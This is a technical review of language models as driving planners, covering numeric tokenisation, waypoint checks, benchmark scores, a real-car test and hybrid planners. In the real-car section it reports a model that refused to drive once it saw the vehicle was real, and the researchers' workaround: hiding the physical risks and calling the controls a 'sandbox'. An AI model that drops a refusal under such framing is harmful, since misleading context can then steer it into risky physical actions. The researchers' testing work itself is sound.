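An untuned model has to guess such conventions, which a fine-tuned model can learn from thousands of examples. If the untuned model read 1.46 as metres per second and kept that speed on a straight road, its last waypoint would be 4.4 metres ahead instead of 8.8, and a researcher might mistake the error for poor spatial reasoning.

Sharan and colleagues give their model much more information. It receives the position, heading and speed of each road user at three moments, along with lane identifiers, lane geometry and the state of the traffic lights. They also test their system on a different benchmark and call the model only in difficult moments, so comparing their results with GPT-Driver's can't show how much the extra information helps.

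### How a coordinate becomes tokens

Language models read and write tokens, which are short pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-3.5 splits the coordinate 23.17 into three: "23", "." and "17". Mao and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the model first chooses the metre and then the centimetre. Training adjusts the model to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i} \log P(\hat{w}_i \mid \hat{w}_1, \ldots, \hat{w}_{i-1}),$$

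where $\hat{w}_i$ is the $i$-th token of the target answer. Only the probability of the correct token counts. Suppose the correct token is "23" and the model gives it a probability of 0.6. The cost is −ln 0.6, or 0.51, whether the remaining 0.4 is on "24" or on "93", though one mistake is a metre and the other is 70 metres. As *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) puts it, the standard objective treats all incorrect numeric tokens equally.

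A model can still learn which numbers are close together, but only indirectly, from many examples. Drivers in similar situations end up at 22.8, 23.1 or 24.0 metres, so the training data shows that neighbouring values are plausible. After fine-tuning, GPT-Driver's average error is below a metre.

The same is true of smoothness. Nothing in the formula compares the fourth waypoint with the third and fifth, or limits how fast the car can accelerate between them. The model takes its earlier waypoints into account, so it can continue a smooth path, but in ordinary generation it can't go back and move a badly placed waypoint.

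Splitting numbers into single digits causes further problems. *SpaceDrive* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that digit-by-digit prediction gives every digit equal importance, although a wrong tens digit moves a waypoint by at least ten metres and a wrong final digit by only centimetres. Nearby values can also differ in every digit, as 19.99 and 20.00 do even though they are only a centimetre apart.

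Several recent training methods take into account how far a wrong number is from the correct one. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) describes one called Number Token Loss, which compares the correct number with the probability-weighted average of the model's candidates. If the correct digit is 5, a model that is evenly split between 4 and 6 averages 5 and receives no penalty, so a second version measures each candidate's distance from the correct digit. *Teaching Metric Distance to Discrete Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) trains the model to give closer answers more probability, so when the correct digit is 5, 4 gets more than 2. It does this separately at each position, so it still treats 19.99 and 20.00 as far apart. According to *DEL* (2026), the plain objective remains dominant in popular model families such as GPT, Llama and Qwen.

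Driving researchers have also changed the model's vocabulary. *WAM-Flow* (2025) adds 20,001 number tokens to a language model because ordinary text tokens don't preserve the distances between numbers. *DriveFine* (2026) divides the range from −100 to +100 metres into 4,000 bins of 5 centimetres, each with its own token. *Less is More* reserves placeholder tokens for continuous values, which is similar to attaching a trajectory head.

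Li and colleagues tested OmniDrive, a fine-tuned model that writes its waypoints as digits, in closed loop on Bench2Drive. Its success rate was below 10%. The planned paths were nearly straight, but their direction swung from side to side. In one illustrated run, the swings grew until the car left the road and hit a guardrail. Li and colleagues attribute the poor performance to the text format.

Their own planner does much better, but it adds estimated depth to the camera images as well as changing the format. In an open-loop test without the car's motion data, adding depth alone cut the L2 error from 2.51 to 1.88 metres, while re-encoding the coordinates in the prompt without adding depth cut it only to 2.42. For a planner that uses cameras, missing depth information may be a bigger problem than how the coordinates are written. GPT-Driver avoids the depth problem because its prompt already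 contains positions in metres.

### Checking the printed example

The car's speed and turning radius can be calculated from the six waypoints in the expected answer. The speed is the distance between neighbouring waypoints divided by the half second between them. The curvature is the change in direction between neighbouring steps divided by the distance between their midpoints, and the turning radius is one divided by the curvature.

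| Time (s) | Waypoint (m) | Step (m) | Speed (m/s) | Direction (degrees right of start) | Turning radius (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.11, 1.14) | 1.15 | 2.3 | 6 | 16 |
| 1.0 | (0.45, 2.28) | 1.19 | 2.4 | 17 | 6.0 |
| 1.5 | (1.12, 3.47) | 1.37 | 2.7 | 29 | 5.7 |
| 2.0 | (2.18, 4.54) | 1.51 | 3.0 | 45 | 5.4 |
| 2.5 | (3.65, 5.29) | 1.65 | 3.3 | 63 | 5.0 |
| 3.0 | (5.49, 5.58) | 1.86 | 3.7 | 81 | 5.6 |

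The car slows from 2.9 to 2.3 m/s as it enters the turn, then speeds up. The target text describes the speed as constant because the code compares only the last planned step, 1.86 metres, with the last past step, 1.46 metres, and ignores any difference under 0.5 metres. Here, that means ignoring a 28% increase in speed.

The path's tightest radius is about 5 metres. Many ordinary cars have a minimum turning radius of 5 to 6 metres at the outer front wheel, and about a metre less at the middle of the rear axle. The path, which was recorded from a human driver, is therefore close to the limit but drivable. A checker that rejected every radius below 6 metres would wrongly reject it.

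Mao and colleagues also print four answers that the fine-tuned model wrote itself. Two of the trajectories are smooth. In the third, the car turns right and its braking eases from about 0.9 to 0.5 m/s², but the final waypoint implies braking at 2.5 m/s². In the fourth, the stated plan is to decelerate to zero, and the steps between waypoints shrink from 43 centimetres to 1, but the last waypoint is 31 centimetres further on, so the car has started moving again. Four examples are too few to show how common such faults are, but these two would be easy to miss in an average L2 error.

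### How a small position error becomes a large acceleration

If $p_i$ is the position at waypoint $i$ and $\Delta t$ the time between waypoints, the implied acceleration is

$$a_i = \frac{p_{i+1} - 2p_i + p_{i-1}}{\Delta t^2}.$$

Moving $p_i$ by $e$ metres changes $a_i$ by $-2e/\Delta t^2$. With half-second spacing, the size of the change is $8e$ m/s², so a waypoint 0.3 metres out of place changes the implied acceleration by 2.4 m/s², which is firm braking. The accelerations at the two neighbouring waypoints change by half as much in the opposite direction, so the car would have to speed up, brake and speed up again within a second and a half.

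L2 error doesn't capture this. Suppose one plan has a single waypoint 0.3 metres out of place and is otherwise perfect. Its average error over six waypoints is 0.05 metres. A second plan is slightly too slow, so its error grows steadily from 0.05 to 0.30 metres and averages 0.175 metres. The second plan's average error is more than three times as large, but it is much more comfortable to ride in because only the initial acceleration changes, by 0.2 m/s².

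Sideways errors follow the same formula, but their effect on steering depends on speed, because curvature is sideways acceleration divided by speed squared. At 3 m/s, a waypoint 0.3 metres to one side implies a turning radius of just under 4 metres, which is too tight for many cars. At 15 m/s, the radius is about 94 metres, which a car can easily steer, though the passengers would feel the same sideways acceleration.

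Rounding sets a lower limit on these errors. With waypoints half a second apart, if three neighbouring positions are each wrong by $e$ in the least favourable directions, the acceleration changes by $16e$. Coordinates with two decimals are off by at most half a centimetre, which can add 0.08 m/s². DriveFine's 5-centimetre bins can add 0.4 m/s² if the middle of the bin represents the position. Both errors are tolerable, but at a spacing of a tenth of a second they grow to 2 and 10 m/s², so a planner with closely spaced waypoints needs more precise coordinates or a smoothing step.

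### What a controller can and cannot fix

The controller that follows the trajectory removes some of this roughness, partly because a badly placed point has no effect at moments when the controller doesn't use it. In Li and colleagues' closed-loop tests, the model outputs six timed waypoints and 20 path points a metre apart. The timed waypoints determine the target speed and which path point to steer towards. Two PID controllers, which react to the current error, its accumulated total and how fast it is changing, then set the acceleration and steering.

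Pure pursuit, a common steering method, shows how the smoothing works. It steers along an arc towards a point a distance $L$ ahead. If that point is $x$ metres to one side, the curvature in the version that Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving*, use is

$$|\kappa| = \min\!\left(\frac{2|x|}{L^2},\; \kappa_{\max}\right),$$

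where $\kappa_{\max}$ is the sharpest turn the car can make. A sideways error of 0.3 metres produces an arc with a radius of 15 metres if the point is 3 metres ahead, but 167 metres if it is 10 metres ahead. Looking further ahead makes the steering calmer, at the price of cutting corners.

When the curvature limit $\kappa_{\max}$ takes effect, the car no longer follows the plan. If the plan is a right-angle turn with a radius of 4 metres and the car's minimum is 5, it finishes the turn a metre wide of the planned path, possibly in the oncoming lane. The car can drive this wider path, but nobody has checked it for collisions.

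This kind of controller doesn't correct other faults. It has no map or list of obstacles, so it will follow a smooth path into a parked car. If a units error halves the planned speed, it will drive at the wrong speed. It can't compensate when the planner keeps changing its intended direction, because each new plan replaces the last before the steering has adjusted to it. OmniDrive also used controllers, and the car still ended up against the guardrail.

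### A checking procedure

These checks go from cheap to expensive, and the later ones make sense only if the earlier ones pass.

1. Parse the answer into exactly six pairs of numbers and record every failure. GPT-Driver's main test script only checks that Python can read the answer's last line. Qiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LightEMMA*, found that GPT-4o broke the required format in 7.78% of frames, while 14 other untuned models did so in at most 1.25% and GPT-5.2 never did. Extracting the numbers despite stray text brought every model below 0.1%. Formatting is now a minor problem, but quietly dropping or rerunning failed scenes still makes a planner look more reliable than it is.

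2. Check the units and axes by comparing the first planned step with the last past one. A sudden halving or doubling of speed suggests a unit error, and a car that sets off sideways suggests swapped axes. The y-axis points forward in GPT-Driver, but in LightEMMA it is the x-axis.

3. Calculate the speed of every step and compare it with the speed limit and the car's current speed. Look for unintended reversing, which a distance alone won't reveal.

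4. Calculate the acceleration, and include the current position and the last past one. Otherwise the check misses a jump between how the car is moving and how the plan begins. In the printed example, that transition contains the strongest braking, about 1.3 m/s². Ordinary tyres on a dry road can't provide much more than 8 to 10 m/s².

5. Calculate the curvature and compare it with a limit that depends on speed. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FeaXDrive*, use the smaller of the car's steering limit and $a_{\text{lat}}/v^2$, where $a_{\text{lat}}$ is the highest acceptable sideways acceleration. If that is 4 m/s², the tightest radius allowed at 15 m/s is 56 metres. They smooth the waypoints first, since small position errors distort curvature. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) sets the curvature to zero below 0.6 m/s. GPT-Driver's stopping example shows why: one of its steps is a single centimetre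 directly to the right, which would otherwise count as a 90-degree turn.

6. Check that the whole car stays on the road. This needs a map, even if the prompt had none. Wang and colleagues test the car's four corners because its centre can be on the road while a corner is not. For the car in GPT-Driver's code, 4.08 by 1.85 metres, each corner is 2.2 metres from the centre. They also reran two planners that generate paths by gradually removing random noise. Leaving the drivable area was a factor in 69% and 57% of the scenes that scored zero, and collisions in 32% and 45%.

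7. Check for collisions using full-sized boxes, and fill in positions between the waypoints. At 15 m/s the car moves 7.5 metres per half-second, so boxes placed only at the waypoints leave gaps of more than 3 metres, enough to miss a pedestrian. In the printed example, the car's centre stays more than 5 metres from the adult's, assuming the adult walks steadily.

Running the same checks on recorded human trajectories first helps test the limits themselves. Recordings contain measurement noise, and a limit that rejects many of them is too strict or needs smoother data.

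If a program repairs a trajectory that fails a check, or replaces it with a safe one, the car may drive better, but the language model is no longer a direct planner. A fair test therefore scores the model's raw trajectory first and reports any repaired version separately, along with how often the repair was needed.

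## Running an untuned model as the only planner: scores and causes of failure

Few researchers have tested an untuned language model as the only planner in closed-loop driving. The best-documented result on nuPlan dates from December 2023, and a search in December 2026 found no test of a current frontier model as the sole planner on nuPlan, NAVSIM or Bench2Drive. In the nearest recent test, in September 2026, four frontier models had to steer a real Toyota around a course of cones in a car park, and one finished. The nuPlan score therefore comes from an old model and may not hold for new ones.

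### GPT-3 on nuPlan

Sharan and colleagues ran the nuPlan experiment to find out how much LLM-ASSIST depended on its rule-based planner, PDM-Closed. They removed the planner and had a language model, which they call GPT-3, write every trajectory in 140 scenes from Val14. The prompt contained instructions and the recent positions, headings and speeds of the car and the objects around it. The model had to return a new eight-second trajectory at every simulation step, up to 150 times per scene. Each trajectory had only four waypoints, two seconds apart.

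| Measure | GPT-3, non-reactive | GPT-3, reactive | PDM-Closed, non-reactive, all of Val14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 18.08 | 22.33 | 92.51 |
| No at-fault collision | 63.04 | 75.18 | 98.05 |
| Time to collision | 60.14 | 73.72 | 93.11 |
| Drivable area | 78.26 | 81.02 | 99.55 |
| Comfort | 57.97 | 56.93 | 95.19 |
| Progress | 31.30 | 31.77 | 91.75 |
| Speed limit | 99.93 | 99.96 | 99.83 |
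| Driving direction | 98.91 | 100.00 | 99.95 |

The non-reactive percentages fit a total of 138 scenes, so two of the 140 apparently produced no result. The car caused a collision in at least 51 of the 138. Together the scenes last less than 35 minutes, so the car caused a collision about every 40 seconds. The time-to-collision figure is only slightly lower than the collision figure, so there were few near misses.

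On average, the car covered only 31% of the human driver's distance, which explains its near-perfect score for keeping to the speed limit. Its high score for driving direction means little, because a car that hardly moves has few chances to travel far against the traffic. Despite driving slowly, it failed the comfort check in 42% of scenes, and it left the drivable area in 30 scenes, more than one in five.

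The model was probably also penalized for covering less than 20% of the distance the human drove, a failure the table doesn't list. In nuPlan's formula, the four weighted terms average about 61 out of 100, and multiplying that by the collision and drivable-area figures gives about 30. The actual score was 18, and the distance penalty could explain the difference. This calculation is rough because it treats the failures as independent.

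In reactive traffic, the share of scenes without an at-fault collision rose to 75%, probably because some of the other vehicles braked in time. Progress barely changed. Sharan and colleagues call the reactive figures reasonable for a model with no explicit training on trajectories. The model did better than random coordinates would have, but plain IDM scores 76 and 77 on Val14.

### What the 77-point gap measures

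Sharan and colleagues report a score of 18.08 for untuned GPT-3 when it plans alone, and 94.80 for the PDM-Closed planner when the same GPT-3 adjusts its settings in difficult moments. Most of the 77-point gap comes from PDM-Closed, which scores almost as well without a language model. The gap doesn't measure the effect of fine-tuning, because no model was fine-tuned for this experiment.

The 140 scenes do not seem unusually hard. With the same limit of one query per step, the assisted planner scored 94.80 on them and 92.52 on all of Val14. The comparison also does not depend on PDM-Closed's copy of the benchmark's scoring formula. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) reports 90.0 on Val14 for a textbook lattice planner, which generates candidate paths and picks the best by its own criteria.

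In one LLM-ASSIST variant, GPT-3 writes coordinates only in difficult moments. This variant scored 90.11, below PDM-Closed's 92.51, so GPT-3's paths were on average worse than the ones PDM-Closed would have driven at those moments.

### Untuned vision-language models on nuScenes

Researchers have tested untuned models more often in open loop than in closed loop, because open-loop tests need far fewer queries. In *OpenEMMA*, Xing, Qian and colleagues (2024) gave three small open models a front-camera image and the car's speed and curvature over the previous five seconds. The models output future speeds and curvatures, which a short program converted into waypoints. No other planner chose or corrected the path.

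Other papers quote an average L2 error of 2.81 m for Qwen2-VL-7B, which was instructed to reason about the scene first. Without the reasoning, the same model's error was lower, at 2.46 m. Xing and colleagues count a prediction as a failure if it is more than 10 metres off within the first second, which is comparable to misjudging the car's speed by 36 km/h. Reasoning cut the failure rate from 24% to 16%, but they say the cases that no longer failed were difficult ones with poor trajectories, which raised the average. The average therefore seems to leave out the failures, so 2.81 m makes the model look better than it was.

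Yang and colleagues list OpenEMMA's error of 2.81 m beside 0.32 m for EMMA, a Gemini model that Waymo trained for driving, and 0.33 m for OpenDriveVLA-3B. That gap doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning either, because OpenEMMA imitates EMMA's method with different models. A more useful comparison is with a car that continues straight ahead at its current speed, which has an error of 0.83 m. OpenEMMA did much worse, although its prompt included the current speed.

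Qiao and colleagues tested 15 untuned models with a similar method. Each model described the front-camera image, chose a high-level action, and then wrote six pairs of speed and curvature values. The table gives the average error in metres over 3,908 frames.

| Family | Oldest model | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 4o: 1.07 | 5.0: 1.07 | 5.2: 1.17 |
| Claude Sonnet | 3.7: 1.08 | 4.0: 1.25 | 4.6: 1.44 |
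| Gemini Flash | 2.0: 1.25 | 2.5: 1.54 | 3.0: 1.10 |
| Qwen-VL | 2.0 (7B): 1.69 | 2.5 (7B): 1.45 | 3.0 (8B): 1.21 |
| Llama | 3.2 (11B): 1.53 | 3.2 (90B): 1.32 | 4.0 Scout: 1.25 |

Qiao and colleagues conclude that newer models are not consistently better at this task. The Qwen and Llama models improved with each newer version tested, while the Claude models got worse. These results don't show how the models would drive in closed loop, and all five companies have since had time to release stronger models.

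The averages follow neither of the usual nuScenes conventions. For GPT-4o, Qiao and colleagues report errors of 0.28, 0.92 and 2.01 m at one, two and three seconds, and 2.34 m at the last waypoint. If 2.01 m were the average over all three seconds, as in the ST-P3 convention, the errors during the third second would have to average more than 4 m, well above the 2.34 m at the last waypoint. The numbers make sense if each is an average over a single second.

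On that reading, GPT-4o's error under the ST-P3 convention is about 0.65 m, which is better than driving straight ahead (0.83 m) but worse than the fine-tuned GPT-Driver (0.44 m) and Ego-MLP (0.35 m), which has no information about other road users. By the same calculation, about ten of the 15 models beat the straight-ahead baseline. Comparing the 15 models with GPT-Driver and Ego-MLP is slightly unfair, because only those two receive a command to turn or go straight.

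In one scene, just after a right turn, many models predicted another sharp right towards an obstacle, because the turn still dominated the recent curvatures in the prompt. In another, the human driver turned left from the leftmost lane and the models went straight, which is hard to count as an error because they had no route. At a red light with a stopped car ahead, some models braked far too abruptly and others continued through the intersection. When a light turned green while a vehicle still blocked the way, some models accelerated at once.

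Untuned models also trail in rarer situations. Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025) is a dataset of such situations. Its rater feedback score measures how closely a plan matches trajectories that people have rated. *dVLM-AD* (2025) lists scores of 5.2 for OpenEMMA, 6.5 for LightEMMA, and 7.5 for NaiveEMMA, a Gemini-based planner that it doesn't mark as untuned. The score allows for more than one good plan, but the test is still open-loop.

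### Frontier models in a real car

Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026), in *DrivingBench*, connected four general-purpose models to a 2022 Toyota Corolla in an empty car park, with a safety driver ready to brake. The models received camera images and directly set the steering, speed and duration of each movement, rather than writing a trajectory. The course was a 127-metre corridor of cones with three turns, and each model had up to three attempts in one continuous conversation.

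| Model | Share of the course completed, by attempt | Median time to issue a movement command |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49%, 100% | 4.9 s |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9%, 10%, 45% | 22.2 s |
| Grok 4.6 | 8%, 11%, 10% | 12.5 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6%, 6%, 6% | 5.4 s |

Astra reached the finish 4 minutes and 44 seconds after its first command, on a course that a person could drive in well under a minute. Eight of the 11 attempts ended at the first turn, mostly because the models misread which side of a diagonal line of cones the lane was on. Astra's first attempt and Fable's third got much further, then failed at a right turn that the models began too late or too gently.

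No model finished on its first try. Astra had the record of its failed attempt in the conversation when it succeeded, and it adjusted its driving by keeping to 0.5–0.8 m/s and requesting 33 observations instead of 13. Sol described its mistake correctly after each attempt but then repeated it.

Each model had only one conversation, so the ranking could easily change. The car's turning radius, typically about 16 metres, made the task harder, and so did the prompt, which greatly overstated how long a turn takes. The lack of traffic and the car's low speed, always below 3 m/s, made it easier.

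An untuned model may also refuse to drive. During development, Astra often refused once the prompt or the tools showed that the vehicle was real, and assurances about the safety driver made it refuse sooner. Ramabadran and colleagues solved this by removing most references to the physical risks and calling the control software a "sandbox".

The closest simulated test from 2026 involves the surrounding traffic instead of the ego vehicle. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, used language models, by default Qwen3.6-27B, to control other vehicles in altered nuPlan scenes. They compared three kinds of output, with 1 as the best possible score:

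| What the model writes | Avoiding collisions | Staying in the drivable area |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | 0.285 | 0.442 |
| Low-level controls | 0.507 | 0.697 |
| High-level actions, which the simulator turns into a path | 0.905 | 0.956 |

These vehicles had special roles, often in awkward situations, so their scores are not comparable with GPT-3's. But the scores suggest that writing a safe path as waypoints was still difficult for a capable open model in 2026.

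Other recent work does not test a language model as a direct driving planner. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra only select recovery manoeuvres during closed-loop driving, and other code turns these into paths. Outside driving, the Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) found that Astra can write numerical robot actions and followed navigation instructions with 92% success, but struggled to coordinate a robot hand's fingers. Astra might do far better than GPT-3 on nuPlan, but its uneven record with physical control makes the size of any improvement hard to guess.

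### Why the plans fail

Sharan and colleagues tested only one version of their direct planner, so their experiment cannot show what caused the low score. Several features of the setup probably contributed.

One cause of failure is the wide spacing of the waypoints. On a bend with a 10-metre radius, a car travelling at 5 m/s covers 10 metres between waypoints two seconds apart. A straight line between them cuts the corner by 1.2 metres, even if both waypoints are correct. With half-second spacing, it cuts the corner by only 8 centimetres. nuPlan's controller also uses only the first two seconds of the plan, so only the first of GPT-3's four waypoints affected the driving.

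The model may also have lacked a usable map. Sharan and colleagues include lane geometry in their general description of the method, but they mention only lane ID numbers when describing this experiment. An ID such as 18553 doesn't show where the road bends. If the model had only these IDs, it is unsurprising that it left the drivable area in a fifth of the scenes.

Frequent replanning is another plausible cause. Language models normally generate text with some randomness, so almost identical scenes can produce different plans. If one plan passes a parked car on the left and the next stops behind it, the car may do neither properly. This would explain why such a slow car was so uncomfortable, but it is a guess without a measurement of how much successive plans differed.

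Gu and colleagues' results suggest that fixing all three would not be enough. In their setup, trajectories have 20 waypoints a tenth of a second apart, the model receives map information as text and as a picture, and it replans only every two seconds. The vehicles still did badly when the model wrote waypoints. However, their setup has a different weakness, because the vehicle cannot react to anything between plans.

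The best-supported cause of failure is that the models are bad at numerical geometry. Gu and colleagues' vehicles did better when the model had to write less geometry, though some of the benefit of high-level actions comes from the simulator, which automatically keeps a safe distance. Ramabadran and colleagues originally let their models choose among path formats, including waypoints in metres. They dropped the idea partly because the models judged absolute distances poorly, but they ran no controlled comparison.

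Qiao and colleagues found that drawing boxes around objects in the image did not reduce the error, which suggests that the models could already identify what mattered. In the red-light scene, some models recognised both the signal and the stopped car but still misjudged the braking. *An interactive enhanced driving dataset for autonomous driving* (2026) tested ten untuned models on questions about bird's-eye videos and found huge errors in physical quantities. GPT-4o's mean absolute error was 1,358, though a few absurd answers could account for an average that large.

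Most of this evidence is about models that estimate distances from images. GPT-3 received positions as numbers and only had to calculate a path, so the evidence that poor geometry caused its low score is less direct.

Two other problems matter in practice but cannot explain GPT-3's score of 18.08. First, Sharan and colleagues could not get Llama2-7B to follow any output format reliably, even with a few examples in the prompt, which ruled out Llama 2 for their system.

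The other problem is delay. Sharan and colleagues report that Llama 2 took three seconds per request to write one set of planner settings. This is not a measurement of GPT-3 writing a trajectory, but at the same rate, the 150 queries in a 15-second scene would take seven and a half minutes. Such a delay does not necessarily lower the score in simulation. Qiao and colleagues' models took between 4.5 and 44.6 seconds per frame, and newer models were generally slower.

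A real car keeps moving while the model prepares its next command. In one DrivingBench attempt, Grok 4.6 issued its last command 17 seconds after its last image. The car had rolled 7.4 metres by then, and it later crossed the line of cones. At 50 km/h, it would have travelled about 236 metres in those 17 seconds.

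## Changing the prompt, or asking for a decision instead of coordinates

Someone who can't train a model can try to improve its driving in two ways. The first is to change the prompt while still asking for a trajectory. The second is to ask for something easier, such as a choice of lane or a maximum speed, and have conventional software draw the path. Prompt changes have brought small and inconsistent gains. Asking for a decision works much better, but the system is no longer a direct planner, and much of its score comes from the conventional software.

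### Reasoning, examples and extra detail

Xing and colleagues tested chain-of-thought prompting by running each of their three small models with and without a reasoning stage, in which the model stated what the car should do, described the scene and listed the road users that mattered.

| Model | L2 error, without → with reasoning | Failure rate, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | 3.24 → 2.98 m | 4.1% → 6.1% |
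| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 3.00 → 2.92 m | 23.9% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 2.46 → 2.81 m | 24.0% → 16.1% |

The paper concludes that reasoning consistently improves both average error and failure rate, but only Llama 3.2 improved on both, and not by much. LLaVA's average error fell, but its failure rate rose by half. The average error seems to leave out failed predictions, so LLaVA's may have fallen partly because it failed on more of the hard scenes.

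Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *LongTail Driving Scenarios with Reasoning Traces*, removed the reasoning from four models trained to drive and scored their trajectories from 0 (a crash) to 10 (close to the human driver's path). Three models' scores rose, one fell, and none changed by more than 0.16. This result may not apply to untuned models, which may depend more on their written reasoning. They also had three untuned models reason in Spanish or Chinese instead of English. This made little difference to Gemini 3.6 Flash but slightly lowered most scores for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5.

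Worked examples look more promising. An earlier version of the same paper reports that general vision-language models planned unreliably in rare situations but improved when the prompt included a few examples. That test was open-loop, and the improved plans may still have been poor. In 2023, Mao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 produced much less accurate trajectories with worked examples than after fine-tuning.

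The number of examples can matter too. The planner in *PersonaDrive* (2026), a fine-tuned VLA, retrieves recorded demonstrations and adds them to its input. Its Bench2Drive driving score was 4.1% lower than the original model's with one demonstration and 4.6% higher with two. The original model uses no retrieval and lacks *PersonaDrive*'s additional fine-tuning. Comparing one demonstration with two is cleaner because the weights are the same, and the score was about 9% higher with two. Four demonstrations scored about the same as two. An untuned model could respond differently, but if one example brings no benefit, a second is probably worth trying.

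Extra detail about the scene has barely helped models that already receive an image. Qiao and colleagues found that adding earlier camera frames brought negligible gains and made each query slower and more expensive. In *Less is More*, leaving the scene description out of the prompt made almost no difference to a fine-tuned planner based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The description matters more for a model that plans from text alone.

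The evidence on temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, comes from LLM-ASSIST, an assisted planner. Sharan and colleagues varied GPT-3's temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, and the score stayed between 91.91 and 92.24. They write that these runs used the version that writes waypoints, but the caption and scores in their table match the version that sets parameters.

Other changes to LLM-ASSIST had similarly small effects. Replacing GPT-3 with GPT-4 raised the score by 0.14 points when the model wrote waypoints and lowered it by 1.05 when it set parameters. Allowing four queries per step instead of one added 0.53 points in non-reactive traffic and 0.04 in reactive traffic. These results are weak evidence about direct planners, because PDM-Closed does most of the driving in LLM-ASSIST and the language model's randomness rarely affects how the car moves. A direct planner that writes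 a new trajectory ten times a second could be far more sensitive to temperature.

### Stating the action in words

Wagner and colleagues also tested whether untuned models are better at making driving decisions than at writing coordinates. They used rare situations recorded in Germany, including roadworks, bad weather and accidents. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 received the front-camera image, the car's past path and an instruction such as "overtake car in front". Each model first described its planned steering and speed changes, then wrote a trajectory for the next five seconds.

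The models often wrote trajectories that didn't match their stated actions, such as slowing down slightly or steering sharply left. When the models reasoned in Spanish, the trajectory matched 71% of GPT-5.6 Luna's stated actions and 57% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Wagner and colleagues therefore discarded the trajectory coordinates and used a simple mathematical model of a car to turn the stated actions into a path.

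The average score rose for all three models. In the scenes where the two versions scored differently, the path from the stated action scored higher 61% of the time for GPT-5.6 Luna, 68% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 85% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

This is unusually good evidence that writing coordinates is itself a problem, because the decision and the trajectory come from the same answer. The mathematical model of the car has no map or list of obstacles, so it can't correct a bad decision. It does include some information about human driving, since Wagner and colleagues used recorded human trajectories to set how hard the car brakes or steers for each phrase.

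The scores were still low, at 4.10 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 4.31 for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A sensible path that ignores the instruction gets 4. The scores were low partly because a few phrases can't describe a path very precisely. When Wagner and colleagues converted the human driver's own actions the same way, the result scored only 5.93, although the human's actual path would score 10 by definition.

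Converting a model's stated actions into trajectories gives worse results when the model already writes good trajectories. Alpamayo 2, which Nvidia trained for driving, scored 5.06 with its own trajectories and 4.69 with those converted from its stated actions. The test is open-loop, although its scores correlate moderately (0.59) with closed-loop driving scores.

### Helping a rule-based planner in difficult moments

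Besides converting words into a path, a conventional planner uses a map, forecasts traffic and compares alternatives. LLM-ASSIST relies on one such planner, PDM-Closed, and calls the language model only when PDM-Closed's own proposals have low predicted scores, for example because a collision looks likely. Depending on the version, the language model then generates either the trajectory or new settings for PDM-Closed.

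| Planner, on Val14 | Non-reactive | Reactive |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed alone | 92.51 | 91.79 |
| GPT-3 writes waypoints | 90.11 | 90.32 |
| GPT-4 writes waypoints | Not reported | 90.46 |
| GPT-3 sets parameters, one query per step | 92.52 | 92.16 |
| GPT-3 sets parameters, up to four queries | 93.05 | 92.20 |
| GPT-4 sets parameters, one query per step | Not reported | 91.11 |

The waypoint version made the driving worse. In non-reactive traffic, the planner lost 3.81% of the collision score, up from 1.95%, so at-fault collisions roughly doubled.

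The model has less room for error when it sets parameters for the planner PDM-Closed than when it writes coordinates. It can change the target speed, the gap to the car in front, the limits on acceleration and braking, and the offset from the lane centre. An offset of 2.5 metres moves the car into the next lane, which PDM-Closed can't do with its usual offsets of up to one metre. PDM-Closed simulates the result and queries the model again if the predicted score is too low. If no attempt is good enough, it uses the one with the highest predicted score.

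Even so, the best gain was only 0.54 points, equivalent to turning six complete failures into perfect drives across the 1,114 scenes of Val14. Sharan and colleagues report 11% fewer dangerous events, which include crashes, near collisions and excessive acceleration. PDM-Closed left little room for improvement on Val14, and Hallgarten and colleagues traced more than half of its worst scores there to faults in the simulation. The benefit could therefore be larger in rare situations, but this test doesn't demonstrate that.

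Much of the gain in reactive traffic seems to come from braking. With one query per step, GPT-3 scored 92.16 when it could control the emergency brake. Without that control, it scored 91.85, only 0.06 points above PDM-Closed alone.

Although GPT-4 is a more capable language model, it wasn't a better assistant. It scored 0.68 points below PDM-Closed, which uses no language model. The two had the same collision figure and almost the same drivable-area figure, but GPT-4's average progress was about a point lower. GPT-4 may have left the car nearly stationary in a few more scenes, which nuPlan penalizes heavily, but the table doesn't list those cases.

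### Choosing a behaviour

interPlan is a better place to look for a benefit, because its 80 scenes include obstacles and lane changes that PDM-Closed can't handle alone. For this test, Hallgarten and colleagues built HybridLLMPlanner, in which an untuned language model chooses one of five behaviours once a second: follow the lane, merge left, merge right, overtake an obstacle, or stop and wait. A program first removes options that make no sense, such as merging left when there is no left lane. Each choice corresponds to a lane centre line and an offset from it, and PDM-Closed searches for a path around that line ten times a second.

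| Scene type | PDM-Closed alone | With Llama-7B | With Llama-13B | With GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction site | 18 | 27 | 36 | 52 |
| Accident | 0 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Pedestrian steps into the road | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Edging around a parked vehicle | 74 | 93 | 82 | 25 |
| Overtaking in the oncoming lane | 9 | 28 | 19 | 9 |
| Lane change, light traffic | 62 | 81 | 71 | 76 |
| Lane change, medium traffic | 62 | 48 | 40 | 34 |
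| Lane change, heavy traffic | 62 | 80 | 77 | 69 |
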